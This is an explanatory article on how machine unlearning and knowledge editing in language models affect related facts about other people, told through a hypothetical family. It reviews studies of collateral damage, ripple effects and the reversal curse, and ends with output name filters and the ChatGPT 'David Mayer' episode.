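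Suppose η is 0.1, the gradient for Mara's birthplace has length 2, and the gradients for two facts about other people each have length 1.5. The first of these facts has a cosine of 0.6 with Mara's birthplace, and the second has a cosine of 0.05. If the model starts by giving each correct answer a probability of one half, one step has these effects:

| Fact | Cosine | Rise in loss | New probability |
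|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's birthplace | 1 | 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.40 | 0.34 |
| A fact with much overlap | 0.6 | 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.42 |
| A fact with little overlap | 0.05 | 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.49 |

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to analyse unlearning, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses the same dot product to compare unlearning methods. Researchers who study knowledge editing also use gradient similarity to predict which other facts an edit will change. The calculation holds for one small step, but real unlearning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way, so Kim and colleagues use it only to predict which facts will get worse and in what order.

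### Whether the damage follows the person

Kim and colleagues found that making a model forget some facts about a person harmed its recall of other facts about that person only slightly more than its recall of facts about other people, though one might expect facts about the same person to overlap more. They tested this with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The model had learned ten question-answer pairs about each author, and gradient ascent then targeted five of them. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for the targeted facts. It had fallen to 0.624 for the other five facts about the same authors and to 0.658 for facts about other authors.

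Forgetting Mara's birthplace might not harm facts about Tomas more than facts about other people, but it might do some harm to facts about everyone. The result may also depend on the model having learned about these authors from separate question-answer pairs. A newspaper article or a memoir describes several people together, and facts learned from the same passage might overlap more.

A deletion request does more damage when it includes facts the model never learned. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five such facts added per author. The targeted facts ended at 0.292, little better than before, while facts about other authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. The model had no specific knowledge of the extra facts to remove, so their gradients overlapped broadly with everything else. If Mara sent the company a complete account of her life to be safe, she could increase the harm to other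 people without removing much more about herself.

The cosine also correctly ranked three automatic ways of writing a forget set by how much unlearning damaged retained facts. For facts the model had not learned, the average gradient had cosines of 0.84, 0.46 and 0.28 with the gradient for retained facts. Unlearning raised the loss on retained facts by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11, respectively.

### A controlled test of entanglement

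These results don't prove that shared representations cause the damage, because forget sets also differ in other ways. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. The models then had to forget biology, which made up about 3.7 percent of the text.

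In each layer, the researchers reserved a small group of weights for biology (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units). The six models spent 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their training under two rules. Biology articles could change only the reserved weights, and those weights were switched off for a random tenth of the other articles so that the model learned to work without them. By three measures, the more training a model had under these rules, the less biology overlapped with other topics in its final layer.

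Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to make every model forget biology. One combines gradient ascent with training on retained text. Another trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third scrambles the model's internal signals for biology text. The researchers compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology.

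With the first and third methods, the loss on other topics rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. With the second, the ratio was about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. The third method did little damage in any model, so its fourfold difference was small in absolute terms.

Unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than its knowledge of distant topics, as expected, since these fields are closest to biology. The retain set contained no text on them, so nothing in the unlearning process protected them. In these fields, the first method again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model, but the third method showed no clear pattern.

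This is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement itself causes some of the damage. However, it comes from tests on broad topics rather than people, and from models far smaller than a commercial chatbot. Wybitul and colleagues also point out that they could not isolate entanglement, because the special training may have altered other properties of the models.

A company would also find the experiment's method hard to apply, because it would have to know before training who would request deletion and reserve weights for each of them. It would then have to decide whether "Tomas is married to Mara" should train his weights or hers.

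### Damage that fades with distance

If overlap causes the damage, accuracy should fall most on facts similar to the target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *RippleBench* with 584 topics related to biological weapons. They ranked Wikipedia articles by textual similarity to each topic and had a language model write multiple-choice questions on the articles, about 353,000 in total. The ripple effect at a given distance in this ranking is the drop in average accuracy after unlearning, across all topics at that distance.

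All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy most near the target and less further away, but they differed in how far the damage spread. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. With TAR and gradient difference, it stayed well below normal even for remote topics. ELM produced almost the same curve on three other models, the largest with 34 billion weights, so the spread seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

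Damage also dropped sharply right beside the target, with the models doing much worse on the original weapons questions than on new questions about the same subjects. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying knowledge. That fits the French and Spanish capitals, and it means a company could damage other people's facts while anyone who rewords the question can still get Mara's.

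*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) found the same order with ordinary Wikipedia passages on ten topics. It measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value for the forgotten passages, 3.8 times for other passages on the same topic, and 2.4 times for passages on different topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively, so on that measure the same-topic passages did only slightly worse than the unrelated ones.

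Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. Their predictor compared the forget set with other passages, using features such as similarity of meaning, shared vocabulary and length. For gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, one version explained 79 percent of the variation in relative damage on topics left out of its training, and 71 percent on a separate held-out topic. Another version reached 82 percent in the first test but only 57 percent in the second. A company could use such a tool to check which facts about Tomas were at risk before it changed the model, though Su and colleagues did not try it on people.

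Some change in neighbouring facts is legitimate, because retraining without the deleted text would cause it too. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore count only the damage that retraining would not have caused. For gradient ascent on linear regression, they proved that this excess damage grows with the square of the overlap between a retained example and the deleted one. Their tests with image classifiers were consistent with this result. When a model that recognises handwritten digits was made to forget the nines, the digits with the most similar representations lost the most accuracy compared with a retrained model.

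They also studied a simplified setting where forgetting means training on random labels. There, further training on retained data can fully repair the damage to the model's performance on those data, but not on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. If language models behave the same way, putting "Tomas works at a shipyard" in the retain set might protect that sentence without protecting the answer to "What does Tomas do for a living?"

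### Well-connected facts

A fact's connections also affect whether unlearning removes it. Shah, Hu and Le studied this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025, revised 2026), using the Harry Potter novels and United States senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a network linking names that appear together in the novels or in Wikipedia articles about the senators. They gave each question an entanglement score, which rose with the number of names in the question and with how close those names were to the central figures in the network.

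Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights answered high-scoring questions correctly more often. The correlation between score and recall was 0.39 to 0.51, where 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. It fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after "Who's Harry Potter", which trains a model to replace specific answers with generic ones. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, which discourages changes in predictions on retained text, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, at −0.14 to −0.25, meaning that the models were now less likely to recall better-connected facts.

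Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so each time gradient ascent suppresses one of those facts, it damages the shared weights again. High-scoring questions were also more likely than low-scoring ones to get a fabricated answer after gradient ascent. A marriage links two people and the people they know, so if this explanation is right, gradient ascent would damage it more than an isolated detail, and the model might then name someone else as Tomas's wife.

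To test whether the score affects accuracy, the researchers reworded questions to raise or lower it, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. After gradient ascent with the KL penalty, raising the score cut correct answers from 13 to 4 percent, and lowering it increased them from 37 to 62 percent. After "Who's Harry Potter", both effects were reversed. But adding a name to a question also changes its wording and the clues it contains.

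Another result fits the explanation badly. Questions that appealed to authority, for example by claiming to come from a records official, had the highest average scores. After gradient ascent, all the models answered these questions correctly more often than the plain versions, although the negative correlation suggests they should have done so less often.

The correlations are also weak, since one of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in recall. The study tested only facts about the subject the model was supposed to forget, so it concerns which of Mara's facts would survive and does not measure the damage to Tomas's.

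### Treating close and distant facts separately

Engineers usually protect other facts by training on a retain set while the model forgets, but this can weaken the forgetting. If the program also takes an ordinary training step of the same size on the neighbour's fact with a cosine of 0.6, that fact's loss falls by 0.045 instead of rising by 0.18. However, the loss on Mara's birthplace then rises by only 0.22 instead of 0.40, so protecting the neighbour's fact undoes almost half of the forgetting.

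In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) present a two-stage method that avoids part of this conflict by dividing the retained data into an adjacent set, closely related to the forget set, and a remote set.

1. **Forget.** The program raises the loss on the forget set as far as it can while keeping the loss on the remote set at its original level. An automatically adjusted penalty enforces that limit. The program leaves the adjacent set out for now, because its gradients would conflict with forgetting, and performance on it usually drops.
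2. **Repair.** The program then trains on the adjacent set, but first removes from each step the part that would change the loss on the forget set or the remote set.

In the example, removing the part of the neighbour's gradient that lies along Mara's leaves a gradient of length 1.2. A descent step of size 0.1 using this gradient lowers the neighbour's loss by about 0.14 and leaves Mara's unchanged, to a first approximation. As the cosine between the two original gradients approaches 1, less of the neighbour's gradient remains to make the repair, and none remains if the adjacent fact is the same marriage the company is trying to erase.

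The repair stage had a flaw when it protected only the average loss on the forget set. That average stayed high, but the model began to answer some of the forgotten examples correctly again, while its loss on others rose to compensate. For Mara, the average could hide the return of exactly those facts that most resemble Tomas's. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the whole spread of losses. They sort the N losses from before the repair (a) and the current ones (b) from smallest to largest, and compare them in order:

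$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i - b_i\right)^2$$

The method worked well on several image and sentence classification tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after unlearning.

| Task | Forget set | Adjacent set | Remote set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: forget aquarium fish, keep other fish | 90.0 → 2.3 | 80.0 → 78.2 | 85.3 → 81.1 |
| Comments about LGBTQ people: forget wrong labels on toxic ones, keep normal ones | 78.1 → 14.3 | 95.5 → 85.9 | 85.6 → 85.2 |
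| Celebrity photos: forget one subgroup of a class, keep the rest of the class | 81.4 → 25.5 | 89.9 → 75.1 | 90.8 → 92.4 |

On the fish photos, a rival method called DELETE forgot slightly more but reduced accuracy on other fish to 2.8 percent. It kept 82.1 percent accuracy on the remote set, so a score based mostly on remote images would have hidden the damage. The advantage was smaller for the comments, where another method, GDR, scored 19.8 percent on the forget set and 83.9 percent on the adjacent set.

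Cheng and colleagues define success as the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set. This differs from matching a retrained model, because a classifier that had never seen an aquarium fish might still recognise one as a fish. None of the three tasks involves recalling facts, and the task with celebrity photos requires the model to classify gender and smiles, not identify the person.

To use the method for Mara, a company would have to decide what belongs in the adjacent set. Tomas's job, Iris's school and Wei's other papers would be reasonable choices, but the company would have to look for information about all three people to protect it.

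### What remains untested for relatives and coauthors

If these findings carry over to people, facts about Tomas or Wei are at risk when they resemble the deleted facts in wording or meaning, or when the model learned both from the same passages. Being married to Mara would matter only to the extent that it made the facts similar. Rinberg and colleagues describe a case close to Wei's, in which an unlearning method might suppress knowledge of two researchers together because their names often appear together, even if their work is unrelated. They did not test this possibility.

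Damage could also spread through a third person. *I-CARE* (2026), a study of models that generate images from text, suggests that forgetting one person might damage what a model knows about another because both were married to the same person, even if the two are not alike. It found such chains among celebrities but does not claim that the people in the middle caused the damage.

The closest experiments on explicit links use a dataset of invented contracts between companies, introduced in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024). *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) used the same dataset and found that a model had more trouble forgetting the contracts between two companies when those contracts were connected to more of the other companies. If family ties behave like these contracts, Mara's marriage would be harder to remove cleanly than her paper with Wei, because it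 connects her to more people.

Tests of forgetting people mostly leave this question open. *PRMU* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, chooses each person's five neighbours by occupation, nationality, year of birth, fame and appearance. By that standard, Mara's neighbours would probably be strangers of her age in the same profession, and Tomas would qualify only if he resembled her in these ways. RWKU's neighbours are linked to the target, but its scores don't separate spouses from colleagues or from people mentioned once on the same page.

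Wu and colleagues' study of invented families comes closer, but it only tried to delete family facts. The greater damage to other family facts could therefore have come from either the family connection or the similarity between the questions.

An experiment could isolate the effect of a relationship by training models on two versions of the same invented town. Tomas would be Mara's husband in one and a stranger to her in the other, but both versions would give him the same job and birthplace and describe him in the same words. Researchers would delete Mara from both models, then compare the facts each retained about Tomas with those retained by a model retrained without her. Any extra loss in the first town would be due to the marriage.

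## Ripple effects when a fact about one person is corrected

Some people ask a company to correct information about them instead of deleting it. Suppose Mara and Tomas divorced in 2023 and Tomas then married Sofia, a teacher, but the company's model still answers that Tomas's wife is Mara. Mara asks the company to correct this. Such corrections also matter for deletion, because some unlearning methods replace an answer.

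After the correction, the model should name Sofia as Tomas's wife and stop describing Tomas as Mara's husband. It should still name Mara and Tomas as the parents of Iris and Erik and place Tomas at the shipyard. A newspaper caption from 2019 that describes Tomas as Mara's husband is harder to classify. The caption was true at the time, and a model that named Sofia as his wife in 2019 would be wrong. But Mara may not want a chatbot to mention her former husband at all. A triple such as (Mara, husband, Tomas) has no date, so a method that edits triples can't distinguish a marriage in 2019 from a current one.

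Researchers call these changes in related facts ripple effects, whether anyone wants them or not.

### How a locate-and-edit method works

Widely used editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT find the part of the model that produces a fact and rewrite that part. They would take four steps to change the answer to "Tomas's wife is" from Mara to Sofia.

1. It finds the layers that matter most to the answer, usually a small group of feed-forward layers, by swapping or disabling signals in the model and measuring the effect. This is called causal tracing.
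2. It calculates a key, which is the signal that stands for Tomas inside one of these layers. The program runs the prompt after several random openings, records the signal at the last piece of his name, and averages the results. Call the average k<sub>*</sub>.
3. It searches for a value v<sub>*</sub>, an output from the layer that makes the rest of the model answer "Sofia".
4. It changes the layer's weights W so that the key k<sub>*</sub> produces the value v<sub>*</sub>.

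The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

Working methods add terms to protect other facts, but this simple version shows where side effects come from. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by

$$\Delta W\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_* \cdot k}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

If the two keys have the same length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A question about Tomas's employer has almost the same key as the question about his wife, because both keys come from his name. The layer's output therefore moves almost as far, and the edit can disturb the answer about his employer even though the divorce did not affect that fact. The key for a question about Mara's husband comes from her name. If its cosine with Tomas's key is 0.05, the output moves only 5 percent as far, and the model will probably still answer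 "Tomas", which is no longer true after the divorce.

Similar keys also cause trouble when a company corrects several facts about one person. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts about each, and applied it to six editing methods on three models, the newest of which was Llama 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different subject. Later edits interfered with earlier ones, and the keys for facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. If the company corrected Tomas's wife, then his address, then his employer, the later corrections could partly undo the first.

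### A test for consequences

Early tests of editing mostly checked whether the model still gave the new answer when the question was reworded and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that also checks facts up to two links from the edited one. The table applies the benchmark's six criteria to an edit that changes Tomas's wife from Mara to Sofia.

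| Criterion | What it checks | Correct result for Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule have changed | Sofia's husband is Tomas, and Mara's is not |
| Compositionality I | The edit combines with facts about the new answer | Tomas's wife is a teacher |
| Compositionality II | The edit combines with facts that lead to the subject | The wife of Iris's father is Sofia |
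| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | "Tom" also has Sofia as his wife |
| Preservation | A new answer leaves other correct answers in place | Mara stays on a list of everyone Tomas has married |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit stay the same | Tomas works at a shipyard, and his children are Iris and Erik |

None of the criteria tests whether the model still gives the right answer for Iris's mother. Relation specificity covers only facts with Tomas as their subject, so an edit could pass every test and still make the model name Sofia as Iris's mother. The benchmark also gives every edited fact a new answer, so it has no case like Mara's, where the correct answer is that she no longer has a husband.

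RippleEdits contains 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 5,000. Half add facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The other half add false facts, such as that Bill Gates's wife is Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. These false edits are split equally between random and popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen, Biran and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand.

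Three editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent accuracy across the models. They scored at least 86.8 percent on aliases in every setting, but their accuracy on logical generalisation varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Relation specificity on GPT-2 averaged 34 to 39 percent, so the edits corrupted most of the facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

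When an edit failed to spread to a related fact, the model often stopped giving the old answer too. In 200 such failures with ROME on the first LLaMA model, the model gave the old answer 20.5 percent of the time, avoided answering 45 percent of the time, and gave a wrong name or unrelated text 34.5 percent of the time. Asked about the wife of Iris's father, a model might name neither Mara nor Sofia.

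The most successful approach put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. On LLaMA, it scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. A company could do the same for Mara, but it would need to store the correction and add it to every relevant conversation.

### Links that a model knows in only one direction

Even an unedited model can link two people in one direction but not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. They asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and GPT-4 named a parent 79 percent of the time. When they gave it those parents' names, it identified the child only 33 percent of the time. They suspect this is because web pages more often start with the celebrity than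 with the parent.

Since they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training text, Berglund and colleagues also trained other models on facts about invented celebrities. One set of sentences always put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest GPT-3 model answered 96.7 percent of questions correctly when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1 percent when given the name and asked for the description. Rewording the training sentences and using larger models did not help. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure is specific to facts learned in training.

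Edits have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, a 2023 paper since updated with newer models, Xu, Ma and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with a method called AlphaEdit. The model recalled 98.45 percent of the edits when asked in the direction of the edit and 0.88 percent when asked in reverse. Putting the new fact in the prompt raised the reverse figure to 51.78 percent. A company could therefore change the answer to "Who is Tomas's wife?" without changing the answer to "Who is Mara's husband?" The reversed questions in the GONE benchmark showed a similar risk for deletion.

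Later work traced the reversal curse to how models learn. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on a fact in one direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. The training objective also matters. On one reversal task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM scored about 80 percent, while Llama, which is trained with a different objective, scored 0. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more data is not enough, because most facts are rare even in internet-sized datasets. They reduced the problem by also training on each text backwards, while keeping names intact.

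A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store it as two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which let them answer many reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for during training, reverse accuracy fell to zero. The models' internal signals for a fact and its reverse were also about as different as signals for separate facts. The models were small and the comparison of signals could detect only simple relationships, but if the result holds more widely, removing Mara's marriage would mean finding and removing two entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how an edit to a model that fills in text in any order can also work in one direction and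 fail in the other.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names in a fact doesn't always produce its reverse. The reverse of "Iris's mother is Mara" is "Mara's daughter is Iris", so a program that checks both directions needs to be given the inverse of each relation.

### Predicting where an edit will spread

The overlap between gradients, which helps explain why forgetting one fact damages others, also helps predict whether the consequences of an edit will follow. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, defined the gradient similarity of two facts x and y as

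$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here q and a are the question and answer for each fact, and ∇P is the gradient of that answer's probability. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then used RippleEdits questions to compare this similarity with how well each edit spread. The correlation reached 0.85. When two facts had dissimilar gradients, changing one usually failed to update the other. In a model that handles both Chinese and English, the similarity between the two versions of a fact was often close to zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other. After a correction in English, a model might still name Mara as Tomas's wife in Finnish.

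High similarity can also cause errors, because it spreads a change even to statements where the change doesn't logically follow. After the researchers changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. After the edit to Tomas's marriage, a model might similarly say that Tomas is not married to Sofia, or name her when asked about his employer.

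Gradient similarity is less useful for protecting relatives, because Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. They also point out that a correlation does not show that gradient similarity causes an edit to spread.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) addressed this gap with a simpler measure called CLaRE. For each fact, CLaRE takes the model's internal signal at the last token of the subject's name, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the signals for two facts. CLaRE needs no gradients, so it ran 2.74 times as fast as gradient similarity and used much less memory. The researchers used it to map the overlaps among 11,427 facts.

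CLaRE was tested on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. One fact in each pair was edited, using each of five editing methods, and the change in the model's output for the other fact was measured. The rank correlation between predicted overlap and actual change was 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. The pairs were chosen to cover a wide range of effects, which may make both measures look better than they would on random pairs.

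A company could use such a map to find facts at risk, including facts about strangers, before it edits the model's information about Tomas's marriage. However, CLaRE predicts only how much an answer will change. A large change could be a correct update to Mara's marital status or the loss of the correct answer about who Iris's mother is, so someone still has to decide whether each change is right.

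### Making the consequences follow

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) edits a fact's consequences along with the fact, rather than relying on the edit to spread. The system finds patterns in Wikidata and turns them into rules, such as that a person's mother is often the father's wife. A language model rates each rule, and the system keeps those labelled "true" or "usually true". When an engineer edits a fact, the system finds the rules that apply, gets any missing names from the model, and makes all the edits together.

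With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on logical generalisation in RippleEdits from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. The success rate for the requested edits fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, because MEMIT performs poorly when making several edits to the same subject. A modified version of MEMIT kept the success rate at 98.2 percent.

These rules would give Iris the wrong mother. In the paper's worked example, Alice's father changes to Carol, so the system makes Carol's spouse Alice's mother. The same rule applies when a father's spouse changes, and makes the new spouse the mother of all his children. If the company changed Tomas's wife to Sofia, the system would make Sofia the mother of Iris and Erik. Most children's mothers may well be married to their fathers, so the rule passes a filter for what is usually true. Dong and colleagues suggest that rules with conditions could handle exceptions.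 Their system can also record two possible consequences of an edit and let a user choose between them.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained small models on 1,000 invented families and left out the facts about fathers and mothers for half of them. With stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training, some models correctly inferred nearly all the missing facts. Edits to these models also spread to related facts, which did not happen in models that had failed to learn the reverse relations. But in the paper's description of an ideal edit, changing A's spouse from C to D should also make A's child the child of D. That makes sense if the edit corrects a mistaken record and D was the other parent all along, but not if the same edit records A's remarriage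 after a divorce.

Newer methods try to update the facts that should change with an edit while preserving those that should not. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured both effects for five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Facts to be preserved were lost more often when their keys were closer together.

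Their own method starts with two lists, one of facts to change and one of facts to preserve. It then plans the new outputs for all the facts on the first list together, by making this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\,\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\|v_i-v_j\|^2$$

As before, k<sub>i</sub> is the key for a fact and v<sub>i</sub> its planned output, while o<sub>i</sub><sup>*</sup> is the new answer. The first term favours outputs that produce the new answers. The second limits how far each output moves, and is stricter when the fact's key is similar to the key of a fact to preserve, a similarity measured by d<sub>i</sub>. The third keeps outputs close together when their keys are close, since one set of weights can't easily turn almost identical keys into very different outputs. The weight s<sub>ij</sub> is larger for closer keys,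 and α and β balance the three terms. If the planned outputs would still give too many wrong answers, the program does not make the edit.

The researchers tested the method on 839 RippleEdits edits to popular subjects. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1 percent for logical generalisation (compared with 63.1 for the best earlier method) and 72.4 percent for relation specificity (compared with 58.7). It made slightly fewer of the requested edits (96.2 percent compared with 99.2), partly because it refused 3.7 percent of them. Without refusals, it still scored above the earlier methods on both kinds of related fact.

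Even so, more than a quarter of the answers about unaffected facts were wrong after the edit. The method also depends on the two lists, and it uses logical rules to build the list of facts to change. If a rule wrongly puts Iris's mother on that list, a better editing method is more likely to make that wrong change.

### Editing compared with unlearning

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly compared editing, using AlphaEdit, with unlearning, using ReLearn, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. The researchers used GPT-4o to build networks of facts in economics, physics, history and biology, with broad concepts at the top and specific facts at the bottom. They changed facts at each level, using between 1 and 10,000 training examples, and then tested the models on related facts.

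Editing more often changed too much, while unlearning more often removed too little. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the researchers sorted failures into overlapping categories.

| Type of failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Changed related facts by mistake | 35% | 15% |
| Kept the old information | 20% | 35% |
| Contradicted related facts | 30% | 12% |
| Got worse at unrelated tasks | 18% | 10% |

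The comparison tested only unlearning that redirects the model to a new answer, so both methods replaced facts. The figures may not apply to unlearning that leaves the model without an answer. The facts also came from school subjects, where the result doesn't affect anyone's relatives.

With those limits, the table suggests different risks for Mara's family. Editing might be more likely to change the model's answer about Iris's mother by mistake, while after unlearning, a question about Tomas might still reveal Mara's marriage. Either method risks contradictions. The same model could output "Tomas's wife is Sofia" for one user and "Mara's husband is Tomas" for another.

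### Which consequences each person wants

An editor who maintains a model's facts wants the model to reflect every true consequence of the divorce. The model should update its facts about both spouses, describe Tomas's wife as a teacher, and keep the 2019 marriage as a past event.

If Mara asked for deletion instead, she would want only some of these ripple effects. She might want the model to stop revealing her marriage to Tomas, whether a user asks about her, about him or about "the former wife of Iris's father". She might also want the 2019 caption removed, although an editor would keep it because it is true. But she could still want the model to name her as Iris's mother, even though that fact helps a user guess that she was once married to Tomas.

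Her relatives may not want the correction to change any facts about them. Nothing about Iris and Erik's parents changed when the marriage ended, and Tomas may want to keep his own history intact, including his years married to Mara.

The correction also affects Sofia, who had no part in the request. Changing the name of Tomas's wife from Mara to Sofia adds a fact about Sofia to the model, perhaps for the first time, and a system that also edits the consequences of a correction might add her job and two stepchildren. The company could avoid this by replacing Mara's name with "unknown", but then the model couldn't answer questions about Tomas's current marriage, which he may want it to get right.

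## Blocking a name in the answers

Unlearning and editing both change a model's weights, which puts facts about other people at risk. A name filter avoids this risk because it only checks the model's answers against a list of names. The model keeps whatever it has learned about Tomas's job or Iris's father unchanged, along with everything it has learned about Mara.

As the model writes, the software around it compares the text so far with the list. If it finds "Mara Lind", it can stop the answer with an error message, show a fixed refusal, cut out the name, or have the model try again without it. Engineers can quickly add a name or remove one they added by mistake. But the filter works only where the company controls the surrounding software. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

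### What the filter does to each kind of fact

The simplest filter blocks any answer containing the exact words "Mara Lind". The table shows how this affects the five kinds of fact, in a version of the case where Mara and Tomas are still married.

| Kind of fact | An answer the filter stops | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| About her alone | "Mara Lind was born in Turku" | "She was born in Turku" |
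| Relationship | "Tomas's wife is Mara Lind" | "Tomas is married and has two children" |
| Joint work | "Mara Lind and Wei wrote the paper" | "Wei and a coauthor wrote the paper" |
| Another person's account of her | "The memoir describes Mara Lind's illness" | "The memoir describes an illness the author's sister had" |
| About others | Only answers that also mention Mara | "Iris's father is Tomas" |

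"Tomas and Mara have two children" would also pass, because it leaves out her surname. Adding "Mara" to the list would block such sentences, but it would also block answers about every other Mara.

The filter can block a true answer about Tomas even if the user has no interest in his wife. For example, a user might ask for a short biography of him, and the model might write three sentences about the shipyard followed by "He is married to Mara Lind." If the filter stops the whole answer, the user doesn't learn about his job either. This loss is easier to work around than damage from unlearning, since the user can still ask where Tomas works.

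Wei's problem is harder to avoid. If the filter blocks an answer that cites the paper, users can't get the citation from the chatbot, and if it removes Mara's name, Wei again appears to be the only author. The least harmful option is probably to write "Wei and a coauthor", which is true but incomplete as a citation.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer" and instead displayed an error message and ended the chat. In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Users comparing results online found that it also happened with the names of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber; and Guido Scorza, who was on the board of Italy's data protection authority.

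Several observations pointed to a filter outside the model. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the names caused no errors when people used OpenAI's models through its service for developers. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would talk about "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it began to write the exact name "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that it also failed when a user typed the name backwards and asked it to read the letters from right to left. That prompt didn't contain the name in its normal order, so the filter had probably caught it in the answer.

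OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and that it was working on a fix. In another statement, which Mind Matters quotes from TechCrunch, the company said ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. By December 3 OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer", but the other five names still produced errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

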